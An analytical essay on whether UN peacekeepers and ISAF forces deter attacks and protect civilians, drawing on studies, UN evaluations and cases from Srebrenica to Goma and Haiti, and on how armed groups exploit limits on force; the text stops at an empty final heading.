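If presence deters, conflicts with more peacekeepers should see less killing. *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War* (Hultman, Kathman and Shannon, 2013) compared monthly numbers of UN personnel with monthly civilian deaths in African conflicts from 1991 to 2008. Its model predicts about 106 civilian deaths a month in an otherwise average conflict with no UN troops, and fewer than two with 8,000 troops. *Beyond Keeping Peace* (2014), by the same researchers, found that 10,000 troops were associated with roughly 70% fewer battle deaths.

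The predicted fall from 106 deaths to fewer than two is too large to take literally. Few conflicts had that many peacekeepers, so the figure depends heavily on the form of the statistical model. The evidence that peacekeepers reduce deaths is stronger than the evidence for how much they reduce them.

The UN also doesn't send peacekeepers at random, which could bias comparisons in either direction. In *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), Virginia Page Fortna found that missions tend to go to the harder cases, where peace is least likely to last by itself, so a simple comparison would make peacekeeping look worse than it is. But large contingents often arrive after the parties have agreed to a ceasefire, and the mission may get credit for a decline in violence that had already begun.

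*The Promise of Peacekeeping* (Carnegie and Mikulaschek, 2020) addresses this problem by using the rotation of African countries through the Security Council's African seats. Members with more power can steer peacekeepers towards the conflicts they care about, so some of the variation in troop numbers comes from the rotation and not from how violent a conflict is. Using only that variation, the study still found that more peacekeepers meant fewer civilian deaths. The method assumes that Council membership affects violence only through peacekeepers, which would be wrong if members also sent mediators or aid to the same places.

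*Protection Through Presence* (Fjelde, Hultman and Nilsson, 2019) tracked where peacekeepers were based within African countries from 2000 to 2011. Rebels killed fewer civilians where peacekeepers were present, which fits the idea of deterrence by presence. Killings by government forces were not clearly lower in those places. The researchers expected this difference, because a mission needs the government's consent to stay in the country and can't easily threaten its army.

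Peacekeepers may reduce killing without ending a war. *Do UN Interventions Cause Peace?* (Gilligan and Sergenti, 2008) matched conflicts that received missions with similar ones that did not. Peace lasted longer where missions arrived after the fighting had ended, but missions sent during a war did not shorten it.

### How often peacekeepers used force

These studies count troops but don't record what the troops did. The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) examined how troops acted in eight missions. Its *Evaluation of the implementation and results of protection of civilians mandates* (2014) drew on 170 interviews and the Secretary-General's regular reports to the Security Council.

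Those reports described 507 incidents involving civilians between 2010 and 2013. Missions reported an immediate military or political response to 101 (20%). The rate was 68% in Abyei, a small area that Sudan and South Sudan both claim, 26% in Congo, and below 10% in Haiti and South Sudan. The ten deadliest attacks killed well over 2,000 people, and no mission reported taking any action while they were under way. Five of the ten took place in Darfur, which had one of the largest peacekeeping missions in the world, so a high troop count didn't guarantee protection.

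In most incidents the peacekeepers were elsewhere and did not arrive in time. Where they were present, they almost never used force to protect civilians. Only four missions reported ever firing a warning shot, and only three reported ever firing with lethal intent. Troops were most likely to shoot to defend themselves or UN property.

Even a show of force was rare, though it could be useful. In December 2011 about 8,000 armed young men from the Lou Nuer community approached the South Sudanese town of Pibor, having just destroyed a neighbouring town. Peacekeepers had not used force to save the first town. At Pibor they supported the national army by moving armoured vehicles into the attackers' path to make them withdraw.

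The 507 don't include attacks that peacekeepers deterred. OIOS judged the deterrent value of UN bases to be enormous but impossible to quantify. The 20% figure describes what missions do once deterrence has failed, so it doesn't contradict the statistical studies. Together, the two kinds of evidence suggest that peacekeepers save lives mostly without shooting, and that they have little to fall back on when an attacker ignores them.

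The UN's peacekeeping department objected that OIOS's evaluation had defined force too narrowly, leaving out military work such as securing an area or escorting civilians to safety, and had neglected the duties of host governments. The International Peace Institute's *OIOS Factsheet* (2020) describes the discussions between the two offices as tense. The department had a point about protection as a whole, since escorting civilians out of danger can save as many people as fighting their attackers. But a militia has little reason to fear an escort that arrives after the attack is over.

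### Where the chain breaks

A UN force commander officially directs all the troops in a mission, but the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) found that many contingents also took orders from home. Some governments attached written or unwritten conditions, known as national caveats, that effectively ruled out the use of force. When the mission gave them an order, contingent commanders phoned their governments, and followed their government's advice if it conflicted with the order. Several commanders confirmed this to the evaluators.

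OIOS knew of no case in which anyone had reported one of these refusals to the Security Council, or even in missions' routine reports to headquarters in New York. The peacekeeping department replied that such problems were exceedingly rare, but it would have known of few if missions did not report them.

In a confidential UN survey in 2013, soldiers also worried that if they fired, they could be court-martialled, sent home, lose pay or be prosecuted by the International Criminal Court. One interviewee said, "There are penalties for action, but no penalties for inaction." A soldier probably puts his career at greater risk by shooting a man he wrongly takes for an attacker than by staying in his vehicle during a massacre.

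Slow reinforcement made matters worse. Missions considered themselves short of helicopters and firepower, and outnumbered over vast areas. Many had scattered their troops among small bases, because villagers and aid workers valued each base and resisted its closure. MONUSCO, the mission in Congo, concluded that this had "salami sliced" its force. More bases allow a mission to raise the alarm in more places but leave fewer soldiers free to respond.

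Finally, a mission can operate only if the host government lets it. Some governments blocked flights and roads. Where government soldiers were doing the killing, missions considered force unrealistic even though their mandates permitted it. Where the army was absent or unwilling to act, a local commander had the authority to act alone but often referred the decision to superiors, which took too long to help the people under attack.

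The UN guidelines, issued three years later, forbid governments to impose caveats without the written agreement of UN headquarters, and warn that a unit that fails to follow the rules of engagement may be sent home. The ban is hard to enforce because the UN has no troops of its own, and a government that dislikes the terms can take its battalion elsewhere. OIOS's *Inspection of the performance of missions' operational responses to Protection of Civilians* (2018) notes that a 2017 review still identified non-response as a central issue, although that was too soon to judge the new guidelines.

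### Srebrenica, 1995

In 1993 the Security Council declared Srebrenica, a besieged town in eastern Bosnia, a safe area, and soon added five others. The Secretary-General estimated that deterring attacks on them through strength would take about 34,000 more troops. According to the UN's own inquiry, *The Fall of Srebrenica* (1999), the Council chose a "light option" of about 7,600 and relied on the threat of NATO air strikes to make up the difference.

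That threat lost much of its credibility in May 1995. NATO aircraft bombed Bosnian Serb ammunition stores, Serb forces seized hundreds of peacekeepers around the country, and the bombing stopped. UN commanders then ordered their troops to put their own safety ahead of the mandate.

Dorn and Langille (2023), in *The Evolution of the Use of Force in Peacekeeping*, describe the Dutch battalion at Srebrenica as too small and poorly equipped to stop the much larger Serb force, with no rapid response force to reinforce it. When the Serbs attacked on 6 July, the Dutch gave up their observation posts one after another. Their requests for air support failed or stalled in a chain of approval that ran through both the UN and NATO.

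The Serb attackers at first planned only to shrink the enclave. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found, in its 2001 judgment against the Serb general Radislav Krstić, that their leader Radovan Karadžić authorised the capture of the town on 9 July, after his troops had met surprisingly little resistance and no significant international reaction. Two aircraft finally dropped bombs on 11 July, but the Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch captives and the strikes ended. Over the following days Serb forces murdered more than 8,000 Muslim men and boys.

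Researchers can seldom see an attacker revise his estimate of *p*, and the order of 9 July is about the closest example on record. A firm response on the first day might not have saved the enclave, since the Dutch could not have won a long battle. But it might have changed what the Serb leaders tried to do, because they raised their aims only after seeing that nobody was stopping them.

Seven weeks later NATO began a much heavier bombing campaign. By then the UN had moved its troops out of the most exposed positions and placed a rapid reaction force with artillery near Sarajevo, so the Serbs could reach few peacekeepers to take hostage. The Serbs withdrew their heavy weapons from around the city and accepted a peace agreement by the end of the year. They were also losing territory to Croatian and Bosnian government troops, so the bombing alone doesn't explain the outcome.

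### Sierra Leone, 2000

The UN sent peacekeepers to Sierra Leone in late 1999 to help carry out a peace agreement with the Revolutionary United Front (RUF), a rebel army notorious for cutting off civilians' hands. Their mandate allowed them to use force to protect civilians under imminent threat, which Dorn and Langille regard as a precedent for later missions. When the peacekeepers began setting up disarmament camps in rebel areas in May 2000, the RUF seized about 500 of them, many without a fight, and took their weapons and vehicles.

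Within days, Britain sent around 1,000 troops to evacuate foreigners, with warships offshore. The troops, who were not under UN command, also secured the airport and the capital and fought off an RUF attack. Most of the captured peacekeepers were released through negotiations with Charles Taylor, the Liberian president who armed the RUF. In July, the UN's own troops, with help from British helicopters, used force to free more than 200 Indian soldiers and observers whom the rebels had surrounded for over two months.

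The Security Council gradually raised the mission's authorised strength from 6,000 to 17,500. The RUF signed a new ceasefire in November 2000, and the fighters had disarmed by early 2002. Peacekeepers who had been easy to kidnap could now enter rebel areas that had been closed to them.

The rescue supports the idea that a lightly armed force needs a credible reserve, but the RUF also faced other pressures. Guinea's army was attacking it from across the border, and the Security Council had imposed sanctions on Taylor's diamond trade. The British also had advantages few UN reserves have, because a single government decided to send them, paid for them and accepted the risk.

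### M23 and the two falls of Goma

UN investigators have repeatedly found that Rwanda supports M23, a rebel group in eastern Congo. In November 2012 M23 captured Goma, a city of around a million people, even though 1,500 UN troops and 7,000 Congolese soldiers were based there, by Dorn and Langille's count. Peacekeepers had fought alongside the army against M23 north of the city, but when the army fled, the peacekeepers let the rebels in.

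UN leaders argued that the mission could act only in support of the Congolese army, which was no longer there. OIOS pointed out that they also had a general mandate to protect civilians and chose not to invoke it.

The fall of the city embarrassed the Security Council, which responded by creating a Force Intervention Brigade in March 2013. About 3,000 soldiers from South Africa, Tanzania and Malawi joined MONUSCO with orders to carry out "targeted offensive operations" against armed groups. The mission publicly told M23 to disarm or face force. The brigade then fought beside the Congolese army, with artillery and attack helicopters, and helped drive M23 from its positions. The group gave up in November.

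OIOS gave robust peacekeeping too much credit for M23's surrender. By then, Western donors had cut aid to Rwanda and pressed it to abandon the group, M23 had split into rival factions, and the Congolese army was fighting better. Still, the mission faced a similar opponent in both years with many of the same contingents, and it became a much more serious obstacle once it had a clear order to fight and troops whose governments had agreed to that in advance.

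M23 took up arms again in late 2021. UN experts estimated that by 2024, 3,000 to 4,000 Rwandan soldiers were in eastern Congo, about as many as there were M23 fighters. The Congolese government had lost patience with MONUSCO and asked it to leave. The mission closed its last bases in South Kivu province in June 2024 but stayed in North Kivu, around Goma.

In January 2025 M23 and Rwandan troops took Goma again. This time UN soldiers, including the intervention brigade, fought beside the Congolese army on the approaches to the city. About 20 foreign soldiers died, some from the UN mission and some from a separate southern African force. MONUSCO (2026) honoured a Uruguayan sergeant, Matias Reyes, for saving 12 badly wounded Congolese soldiers under heavy fire during the battle.

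The mission was allowed to attack in 2025 and used some of its strength, but M23 had Rwanda's regular army behind it, so deterrence now depended on what Rwanda stood to lose. In 2012 and 2013, the cuts in aid had come before M23's defeat, but this time the main Western sanctions came only after Goma had fallen.

Since then MONUSCO has helped monitor a ceasefire that the two sides barely keep. They agreed in Doha in October 2025 to set up a joint monitoring body, which existed only on paper for six months (allAfrica's *La RDC envoie trois officiers pour le mécanisme de cessez-le-feu dans l'Est* (2026)). In July 2026 a UN helicopter flew three Congolese officers to Goma to complete its staff, while fighting continued in parts of North and South Kivu (allAfrica's *Le mécanisme conjoint de vérification du cessez-le-feu entre le Gouvernement et l'AFC/M23* (2026)). The body began to deploy in September,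 and MONUSCO's head, James Swan, said it needed more equipment and logistical support (allAfrica's *La MONUSCO réaffirme son appui au mécanisme de suivi et de vérification* (2026)).

Monitoring can increase the political damage a violator suffers by establishing who committed the violation. It does not make violations militarily harder or riskier, so it will restrain M23 only as far as the group or Rwanda cares about being caught.

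### Haiti's Gang Suppression Force

The Security Council gave the Gang Suppression Force in Haiti an offensive mandate from the start. Gangs control much of the capital, Port-au-Prince, and a small Kenyan-led police mission had failed to push them back. In 2025 the Council replaced that mission with the new force, which has UN backing but is not a UN peacekeeping mission, and authorised about 5,500 personnel. The force formally began operations on 8 October 2026 with troops from Chad, El Salvador, Guatemala, Jamaica, Mongolia and Sri Lanka, according to HaitiLibre's *Operational launch of the Gang Suppression Force*.

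The force in Haiti started well below strength. HaitiLibre's *BINUH and GSF report the situation in Haiti to the Security Council* describes a briefing on 19 October at which the force's representative, Jack Christofides, reported just over 2,000 troops and a serious shortage of vehicles, communications and intelligence. Clashes with gangs had risen from 2 to 15 in a month. Haiti's justice system had already released 18 of 26 people recently arrested, so arrests often failed to keep suspects off the streets.

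By then gangs had fired on an armoured vehicle and left four Salvadoran soldiers missing. ABC News' *Gangs in Haiti target foreign troops in biggest attack since new force* (2026) describes this as the first major attack on the force. Searchers later found four bodies outside the capital that were believed to be those of the soldiers, according to The Straits Times' *Bodies of ambushed Salvadoran soldiers found in Haiti, New York Times reports* (2026).

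President Bukele of El Salvador, rather than the Security Council, sent a reserve of some 2,500 more soldiers. His mass arrests had broken the gangs at home. The soldiers came to search for the missing men and stayed to fight Haiti's gangs. La Nación's *Intervención militar de Bukele en Haití* lists open questions about the mission's cost, its agreement with Haiti, who supervises it and how it will end.

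On 2 and 3 December these troops, alongside Haitian police and a private security company, retook a power plant and the coast guard headquarters in Carrefour, on the edge of the capital, while helicopters fired on targets. ABC News' *Forces snatch critical territory back from Haitian gangs as many celebrate* (2026) reports that the local police station had been without officers for more than three years. In a separate operation, the UN-backed force arrested 40 suspected gang members near the international airport.

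The gangs in Carrefour have learned that killing foreign soldiers can bring a much larger force. After a few days, it is too early to tell whether this deters them. Rio's police also took Alemão by force in 2025, but the gang still controlled it a year later. When the Council renewed the force's mandate in September, Haiti's ambassador said, "It is not enough to take territory from the gangs" (HaitiLibre, *Renewal of the GSF mandate and reactions at the Security Council*). China abstained, and its delegate doubted that a foreign force could solve a problem rooted in poverty and in collusion between police and gangs.

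The heavier methods also make it harder to keep force proportionate. The UN has estimated that up to half of Haiti's gang members are children. A helicopter crew firing at night can't tell a 13-year-old lookout from the man who recruited him. A patrol that makes arrests can hand a child to the authorities, as the UN-backed force did with one minor in December.

### Should peacekeepers attack?

UN peacekeeping rests on three principles: the consent of the parties, impartiality, and no force except in self-defence or defence of the mandate. Many governments that supply troops think offensive mandates like the one for Congo stretch all three. Their main worry is reprisals. A rebel group attacked by the UN has a strong reason to retaliate, and may not distinguish between the brigade that bombed it and an engineering unit mending a road nearby. If UN troops fight as combatants, the law of war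 also lets their enemies target them. Aid workers told OIOS they feared that armed groups would come to see them and the troops as part of the same operation.

Mali is the best example for critics of robust mandates. The Security Council told its mission there to help the government restore state authority in areas where jihadist groups were fighting the government. Attackers killed more than 170 peacekeepers over ten years. Although the mission had taken the government's side, the government withdrew its consent in 2023 and ordered the mission to leave.

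Some researchers think force is the wrong tool for peacekeepers. Lise Morjé Howard argues in *Power in Peacekeeping* (2019) that missions get results mainly through persuasion, inducements and coercion that stops short of attack. Her argument fits the statistical evidence that missions save lives while rarely shooting.

Supporters of robust mandates reply that a mission can be impartial without treating every party alike. A panel led by the diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi argued in 2000 that impartiality means loyalty to the mandate and the UN Charter, and that a mission may become complicit in evil if it treats a party that repeatedly breaks its commitments the same as one that honors them. Missions also lose consent by failing to act. In July 2022 crowds in eastern Congo stormed UN bases because they believed the mission had failed to protect them. Dorn and Langille observe that the UN has caused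 far more outrage by failing to use force than by misusing it.

On reprisals, supporters of using force claim that weakness invites attack. Carlos Alberto dos Santos Cruz, a Brazilian general who commanded the UN force in Congo during the defeat of M23, argued in a 2017 report for the UN that missions lose soldiers because they fail to act, and that the blue helmet no longer protects anyone. He had seen force work against M23, but nobody has compared enough missions to show whether he is right in general. OIOS found no record of a peacekeeper who had died while standing between civilians and their attackers, but peacekeepers had so rarely tried this that the finding is weak evidence that it is safe.

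Each side can cite Bosnia. In May 1995 air strikes led to mass hostage-taking, as critics would predict, but heavier strikes in August did not, because the UN had moved its people first. The danger seems greatest for a mission that makes enemies while its soldiers are still scattered across places it can't defend. Bringing them together leaves villages without a base nearby, so the mission gives up part of the deterrence by presence for which the evidence is strongest.

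### Bad rules, or good rules left unused?

Rwanda in 1994 is a clear case of rules preventing action. As Dorn and Langille recount, the UN commander, Roméo Dallaire, learned of plans to attack the Tutsi minority and asked permission to act against the militias' arms supplies, but UN headquarters refused. After extremists murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium withdrew its contingent, and the Security Council cut the force from 2,548 troops to about 300 during the genocide. More than 800,000 people died. Dallaire believed that 5,000 well-trained troops could have stopped the killing in the capital, though no one can test that.

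Rules only partly explain the failure at Srebrenica. The order to put the troops' safety first and the double approval required for air strikes delayed or discouraged force when it might have mattered. But the mandate allowed peacekeepers to shoot back at an attack on the safe area, and the Dutch hardly did so. They also had too few soldiers to sustain such a fight.

Peacekeepers already had permission to use force in Sierra Leone and in most of the incidents that OIOS examined. Every mandate to protect civilians that it reviewed allowed force as a last resort. At Goma in 2012, the mission's leaders read their mandate more narrowly than its text required. In 2025, the mission had all the authority it needed but too little strength.

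Minimum force harmed these missions indirectly. Soldiers expected to be punished if they fired too soon but not if they never fired, so they behaved as if the rules were stricter than they were. Armed groups could judge the rules only from that behaviour, so they had no reason to think the rules allowed more force. An army about to massacre a town easily meets the standard for deadly force, and none of these missions failed because the rule required soldiers to use less.

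## How opponents exploit limits on force

Armed groups can learn in detail how a restrained force responds to attacks. American troops in Afghanistan believed that the Taliban knew how long a helicopter took to arrive and whether soldiers would fire at a man who had put down his rifle. An opponent who knows this can plan his attacks so that the rules forbid the response that would hurt him most.

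Opponents may hide among civilians, drop their weapons after an ambush, or keep each violation too small to justify a strong response. They may also provoke soldiers into using too much force, or falsely accuse them of it. Much of the evidence comes from Afghanistan after 2009, when the commander of ISAF, the NATO-led force, tightened its limits on firepower.

### The 2009 tactical directive

By UN counts, foreign and Afghan government forces killed 828 civilians in 2008, 552 of them in air strikes. General Stanley McChrystal, who took over ISAF in mid-2009, thought ISAF could lose the war because of such deaths. In early July he issued a tactical directive, a commander's guidance on how to apply the rules of engagement. The ICRC's *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force* reproduces the parts ISAF released.

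The directive allowed air strikes, artillery and mortar fire on residential compounds only under narrow conditions, which ISAF kept secret. Troops could not fire into a mosque except in self-defence, and Afghan forces were to carry out any entry into a home. Despite these limits, commanders could still defend their soldiers' lives when no other option would counter the threat. McChrystal wrote that the Taliban could not defeat ISAF militarily, but that ISAF could defeat itself. He accepted that restraint would put troops at risk, but thought an alienated population would put them at greater risk.

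Using ISAF's own records, Felter and Shapiro found that the force had killed or wounded about one civilian per 25 combat incidents before the directive and about one per 50 afterwards. The drop began in late May, some weeks before the directive, so the written rules can't explain all of it. Combat incidents also increased that summer, which would have lowered the ratio even if ISAF had harmed the same number of civilians.

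The UN's yearly counts of deaths don't have that problem.

| Year | All civilian deaths | Deaths caused by foreign and Afghan government forces | Of these, in air strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | about 2,120 | 828 | 552 |
| 2009 | 2,412 | 596 | 359 |
| 2010 | 2,777 | 440 | 171 |

Felter and Shapiro report that casualties attributed to these forces fell by 28% in the year after the directive. That figure matches the fall in deaths between 2008 and 2009, but half of 2009 came before the directive, so 2010 is a better test. *Afghanistan Annual Report on Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict 2010* (2011), by the UN mission (UNAMA) and the Afghan human rights commission (AIHRC), found that deaths caused by these forces fell by another 26%, and deaths and injuries together by 21%. That year the forces grew by 107,000 and fought more.

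Total civilian deaths still rose, because insurgents killed 2,080 civilians in 2010, 28% more than the year before. They assassinated 462 civilians, more than double the 2009 figure. Felter and Shapiro concede that the limits on firepower "protected the Taliban as well" and probably contributed to the rise, but their data only weakly support that link. Insurgents caused about 0.15 civilian casualties per combat incident throughout 2009, so they harmed more people that year mainly because there was more fighting. Nobody knows how many of the later bombers and assassins would have died in air strikes that ISAF decided not to carry out.

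### Dropping the rifle

In February 2010, 15,000 troops attacked Marja, a Taliban stronghold in Helmand province. The Associated Press's *Troops strict war rules slow Afghan offensive* describes a platoon of Marines who repeatedly saw men drop their guns into ditches and walk away among the civilians. Troops said they could not shoot a man leaving a building they had taken fire from unless he was carrying a weapon or they had seen him drop one. Small Wars Journal's *Rules of Engagement* (2010) quotes a New York Times headline about a bolder version of this tactic, in which a gunman wounded by a patrol gets rid of his rifle and asks the same patrol for a bandage.

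A fighter who uses this method must know that soldiers need to see a weapon, and roughly how long he has before they identify him. He must also break off the attack and leave his rifle behind, at least until he can come back for it, so the method suits harassment better than holding ground.

Journalists could not establish how often this happened, and most of the accounts come from soldiers who disliked the rules. Even the soldiers could not always tell whether they had let a fighter go. CBS News' *Soldiers Decry Military's Use of Force Rules* recounts how Marines in Marja met three unarmed men beside a motorcycle, suspected them of being Taliban, and let them leave. The rule may have protected three civilians, or it may have freed three fighters whom the Marines would have to fight later.

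The Taliban also exploited response times. Marines told the Associated Press (2010) that firefights often lasted 15 to 20 minutes because the gunmen knew how long it took to call in helicopters or mortars. If no air support came, the gunmen often started shooting again. In Marja, one request for support took 90 minutes because the allied forces first had to identify who was firing.

The rules changed the soldiers' behaviour too. RAND's *Why U.S. Soldiers in Afghanistan Are So Frustrated* (2010) reports that pilots often could not attack without seeing a weapon, so some troops took the extra risk of showing themselves to draw fire and get air support approved.

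### Refused air support and American deaths

A Ranger officer told Felter and Shapiro about a platoon that came under fire from a two-storey compound. The gunfire seriously wounded one Ranger. The platoon's grenades, machine guns and recoilless rifle could not get through the thick walls, so the platoon asked for a Hellfire missile from a helicopter overhead. Its superiors refused and ordered it back to base. At Ganjgal in September 2009, more than 150 Taliban fighters surrounded American and Afghan troops while headquarters spent hours turning down Captain William Swenson's requests for air strikes. Five Americans and eight Afghan soldiers died, according to The Washington Times' *Increase in battlefield deaths linked to new rules of engagement in Afghanistan* (2013).

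The directive contained an exception for self-defence, so the text alone does not explain such refusals. General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal in July 2010, reviewed the rules and judged them generally sound, but found that some subordinate commanders had added their own restrictions. CBS News reports that officers feared for their careers if they called in a strike that killed civilians, and McChrystal had reprimanded four officers over one that killed 23. Like the UN peacekeepers who expected punishment only for shooting, these officers had an incentive to be stricter than their orders.

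Petraeus issued a revised directive on 1 August 2010, and ISAF's *Gen. Petraeus updates guidance on use of force* (2010) gives the unclassified text. The directive barred subordinates from adding restrictions without his approval and called it a moral imperative to protect both Afghan civilians and the troops. It also prohibited strikes unless the person approving them had first determined that no civilians were present, with two secret exceptions that concerned risk to friendly forces. Parts of the text support both the Christian Science Monitor's *Afghanistan war*, which described the revision as a relaxation around the edges, and Time's *Quotes of the Day* (2010), which described it as adding restrictions.

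Critics blamed the rules for a rise in American deaths. The Washington Times counted 499 in 2010, about three times as many as in 2008. The number of American troops had roughly doubled to 85,000, so deaths per soldier rose by about half. James Russell of the Naval Postgraduate School, who had done research in Afghanistan, thought deaths rose mainly because the extra troops went to fight the Taliban in Helmand, on ground the Taliban controlled. Roadside bombs killed more of the troops than anything else, and an air strike during a firefight does not remove a bomb already in the road. Critics reply that a fighter who escapes can plant another bomb later.

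In 2011, 419 of about 100,000 American troops in Afghanistan died, or 4.2 per thousand. The rate was down from 5.9 the year before and close to that of 2008, although ISAF still limited air strikes. Critics could credit the fall to Petraeus's revision of the rules, but the Taliban had also lost ground in Helmand by then. Russell knew of no way to isolate the effect of the rules.

The opposite claim, that restraint reduces attacks, has no better support. Time's *McChrystal's Rules Helped Reduce Attacks, Study Says* (2010) credited the rules with reducing insurgent attacks, but the study it reported, by Condra and colleagues, examined attacks after ISAF harmed civilians and did not test the rules. Petraeus and a co-author later wrote that between 2010 and 2012 civilian casualties caused by ISAF fell by 41% and American losses in ground fighting by 22%. Restraint and troop safety can evidently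 improve together, though ground fighting also declined in 2012 and Petraeus was judging his own policy.

American policy has since moved towards looser limits. In 2017 the Pentagon stopped requiring troops to be close to Taliban fighters before aircraft could strike the fighters (Linehan, 2017, *What Mattis' New Rules Of Engagement Mean For The War In Afghanistan*). Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Pentagon launched a programme to reduce civilian harm in 2022 and ended it in 2025, and that the administration lowered the level of authority needed for lethal force. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that the US military has killed hundreds of noncombatants since gutting the programme, and that the reaction may bring part of it back.

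### Human shields

Most insurgents who hide among civilians simply live there. A human shield, by contrast, is a civilian whom a fighter deliberately uses to protect himself or a military target. The UN mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA) and the Afghan human rights commission (AIHRC) accused the Taliban of using human shields in the south of the country, and Islamic State used them in the battles for Mosul in Iraq and Manbij in Syria, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US War Manual Clarifies Rules on Human Shields*.

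Human shields help a fighter only if his enemy can see them and cares whether they die. Using them loses him goodwill, and villagers he has endangered may inform on him once they are safe. It also violates the law of war, but under Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, one side's violation does not release the other from its duties to civilians.

Suppose insurgents force ten villagers to stand around a rocket launcher. If the villagers count fully in the proportionality calculation, their expected deaths may be excessive, which would make attacking the launcher unlawful. The insurgents would then benefit from breaking the law. In 2015 the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* tried to avoid this result by declaring that harm to human shields did "not prohibit attacks under the proportionality rule".

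The legal scholar Adil Haque objected that this stripped protection from people who had done nothing wrong. According to an article on the legal website Just Security, Israel's Supreme Court requires proportionality even when fighters force civilians to act as shields, and Michael Schmitt, an authority on the law of war, called the opposite position an "extreme view".

Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force lawyer, defended the manual by arguing that counting human shields encourages the enemy to use more of them. *Chink in the Armor*, a law review article, goes further and argues that combatants will give up the tactic only if shields never prevent an attack on the target they protect.

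Disregarding human shields would deter insurgents from using them only if armies did so very consistently, because a few commanders who held their fire would keep the tactic worthwhile. Insurgents may also benefit when the shields are killed. If an American bomb destroys a launcher and kills ten villagers, the insurgents lose the launcher but may gain recruits, since attacks in Afghanistan tended to rise for months after ISAF harmed civilians. An army that disregards shields therefore gives insurgents less protection but more material for propaganda, and civilians used as shields would die before the insurgents learned that the rule had changed.

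The label "human shield" can also be abused. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Human Shields* argues, with Gaza as an example, that if an army can treat everyone near its targets as a shield, the category "civilian" loses its meaning. Fighters sometimes plan to exploit civilians. *Targeting of Persons* cites Israel's finding that Hamas manuals describe drawing Israeli troops into densely populated areas. But such a plan doesn't show whether nearby civilians agreed to it or even knew about it.

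The Pentagon revised its manual in December 2016, reversing its position on human shields. Just Security explains that under the revised manual, harm to shields may make an attack unlawful, though the manual leaves room to treat some volunteers as taking part in the fighting. The party that uses shields is responsible for their injuries, and an attacker who fails to take feasible precautions may share that responsibility. The law therefore still gives insurgents some reason to use shields. Armies can reduce the benefit by waiting until the civilians are gone or by choosing a smaller weapon, but either may let the target escape.

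### Many small violations

Opponents can use human shields to make a strong response more likely to harm civilians. They can also divide a large violation into a series of violations, each too small to justify a strong response. Strategists call this method salami tactics.

Suppose a militia wants ten farms on the far side of a ceasefire line, and peacekeepers protest if it seizes one farm but use force if it seizes two or more at once. If the militia seizes all ten at once, the peacekeepers drive it back and it gains nothing. If it takes one farm a month, no single seizure reaches the threshold for force, and after ten months it has all ten.

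To gain ground through violations too small to trigger a forceful response, a militia must know roughly where the threshold for force lies and that the peacekeepers judge each violation separately. The tactic is slow, and every step carries a small risk. It also requires a goal that can be reached in stages. A militia can take a valley one farm at a time, but it can't assassinate a mayor that way.

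Peacekeepers can counter this by adding up the violations. If they respond when the running total reaches 2, the militia keeps one farm and meets force when it takes the second. But honest people also break rules by accident. A farmer who crosses the line ten times, with a 5% chance each time of committing a violation of size 1 by mistake, could also reach a total of 2.

| Rule for a strong response | Farms the militia takes first | Chance that an honest farmer triggers it |
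|---|---|---|
| Any single violation of size 2 | 10 | 0% |
| Running total of 2 | 1 | 9% |
| Running total of 4 | 3 | 0.1% |

A higher cumulative threshold spares almost all the honest farmers but gives the militia two more farms. The peacekeepers can improve this trade-off only if they get better at telling mistakes from deliberate violations.

They also need to keep counting old violations. Suppose they carry over a share *d* of the running total from each month to the next. With one new violation a month, the total climbs towards 1/(1 − *d*). If *d* is a half or less, the total never reaches 2, and the militia can continue indefinitely. If *d* is 0.8, the total passes 2 in the third month. When a battalion goes home without handing over its records, none of the total carries over.

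Even when peacekeepers have perfect records of past violations, minimum force limits how they can respond to the accumulated harm. Nine stolen farms don't justify shooting someone over the tenth. A pattern can help show hostile intent, but it more readily justifies arrests, sanctions or a permanent patrol.

Peacekeepers could instead vary the threshold, so that the militia can't predict which violations will bring a response. If each small seizure has a one-in-five chance of leading to arrests, the chance that ten seizures all go unpunished is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Each response must still be proportionate to the violation, so peacekeepers can randomise arrests and inspections, but they can't shoot at one trespasser in five to deter the others.

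Unclear thresholds also endanger civilians. *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, examined the American rule that lets troops fire at someone who shows "hostile intent", defined as a threat of imminent force. The rule's only guidance on "imminent" was that it did not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous. One military lawyer explained, "You know it when you see it." From 2008 to 2013, the kinds of operation that often depended on judging hostile intent killed 2,050 Afghan civilians, about 70% of all civilians killed by foreign and Afghan government forces. Mistakes about intent caused only some of these deaths, and public records don't show how many.

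### Provocation and false accusations

An opponent who provokes soldiers hopes they will exceed their limits on force. He must expect them to lose control or use heavy weapons, and onlookers to blame them more than him. He can lose fighters in the attempt, and if the soldiers hold their fire, people may blame him for the injuries.

Strict rules on force are partly a defence against provocation. The Marines in Garmsir who held their fire while being pelted with bricks gave the Taliban no civilian deaths to exploit, though several of them were injured. A force that wants to resist provocation must persuade its members to accept the risk of injury, which armour and shields can reduce.

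A false rumour that Americans had defaced a Koran was behind that riot. False accusation is the easiest of these methods. The opponent needs to know only that an allegation will lead to an inquiry, a public outcry or tighter rules, and that soldiers can't quickly disprove it. If people find him out, he loses credibility. In Garmsir the crowd dispersed once word spread that the Taliban had invented the story.

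Disputed incidents are often harder to settle. A Ranger officer said that in Ghazni province in 2010, American bullets passed through a gunman and hit a woman behind him whom the soldiers couldn't see. The unit's inquiry, supported by images, reached the same conclusion. An Afghan presidential inquiry concluded that the Americans had killed several women and children without provocation and that there had been no Taliban in the house. Felter and Shapiro treat the Afghan version as misinformation, but they rely on the American officer for the story. Another Ranger officer told them that his men feared such accusations could shut down their whole task force.

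Cameras and quick, public investigations are the natural way to counter false claims of abuse. They take money and time, and forces resist them partly because they also expose genuine abuses. UNAMA and AIHRC criticised foreign forces for persistently failing to be transparent about how they investigated civilian casualties. Afghans could hardly be confident in dismissing false claims when they couldn't see how ISAF had handled real civilian deaths, such as those of the 12 people American rockets killed in a house during the Marja offensive.

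### Secret rules and public resolve

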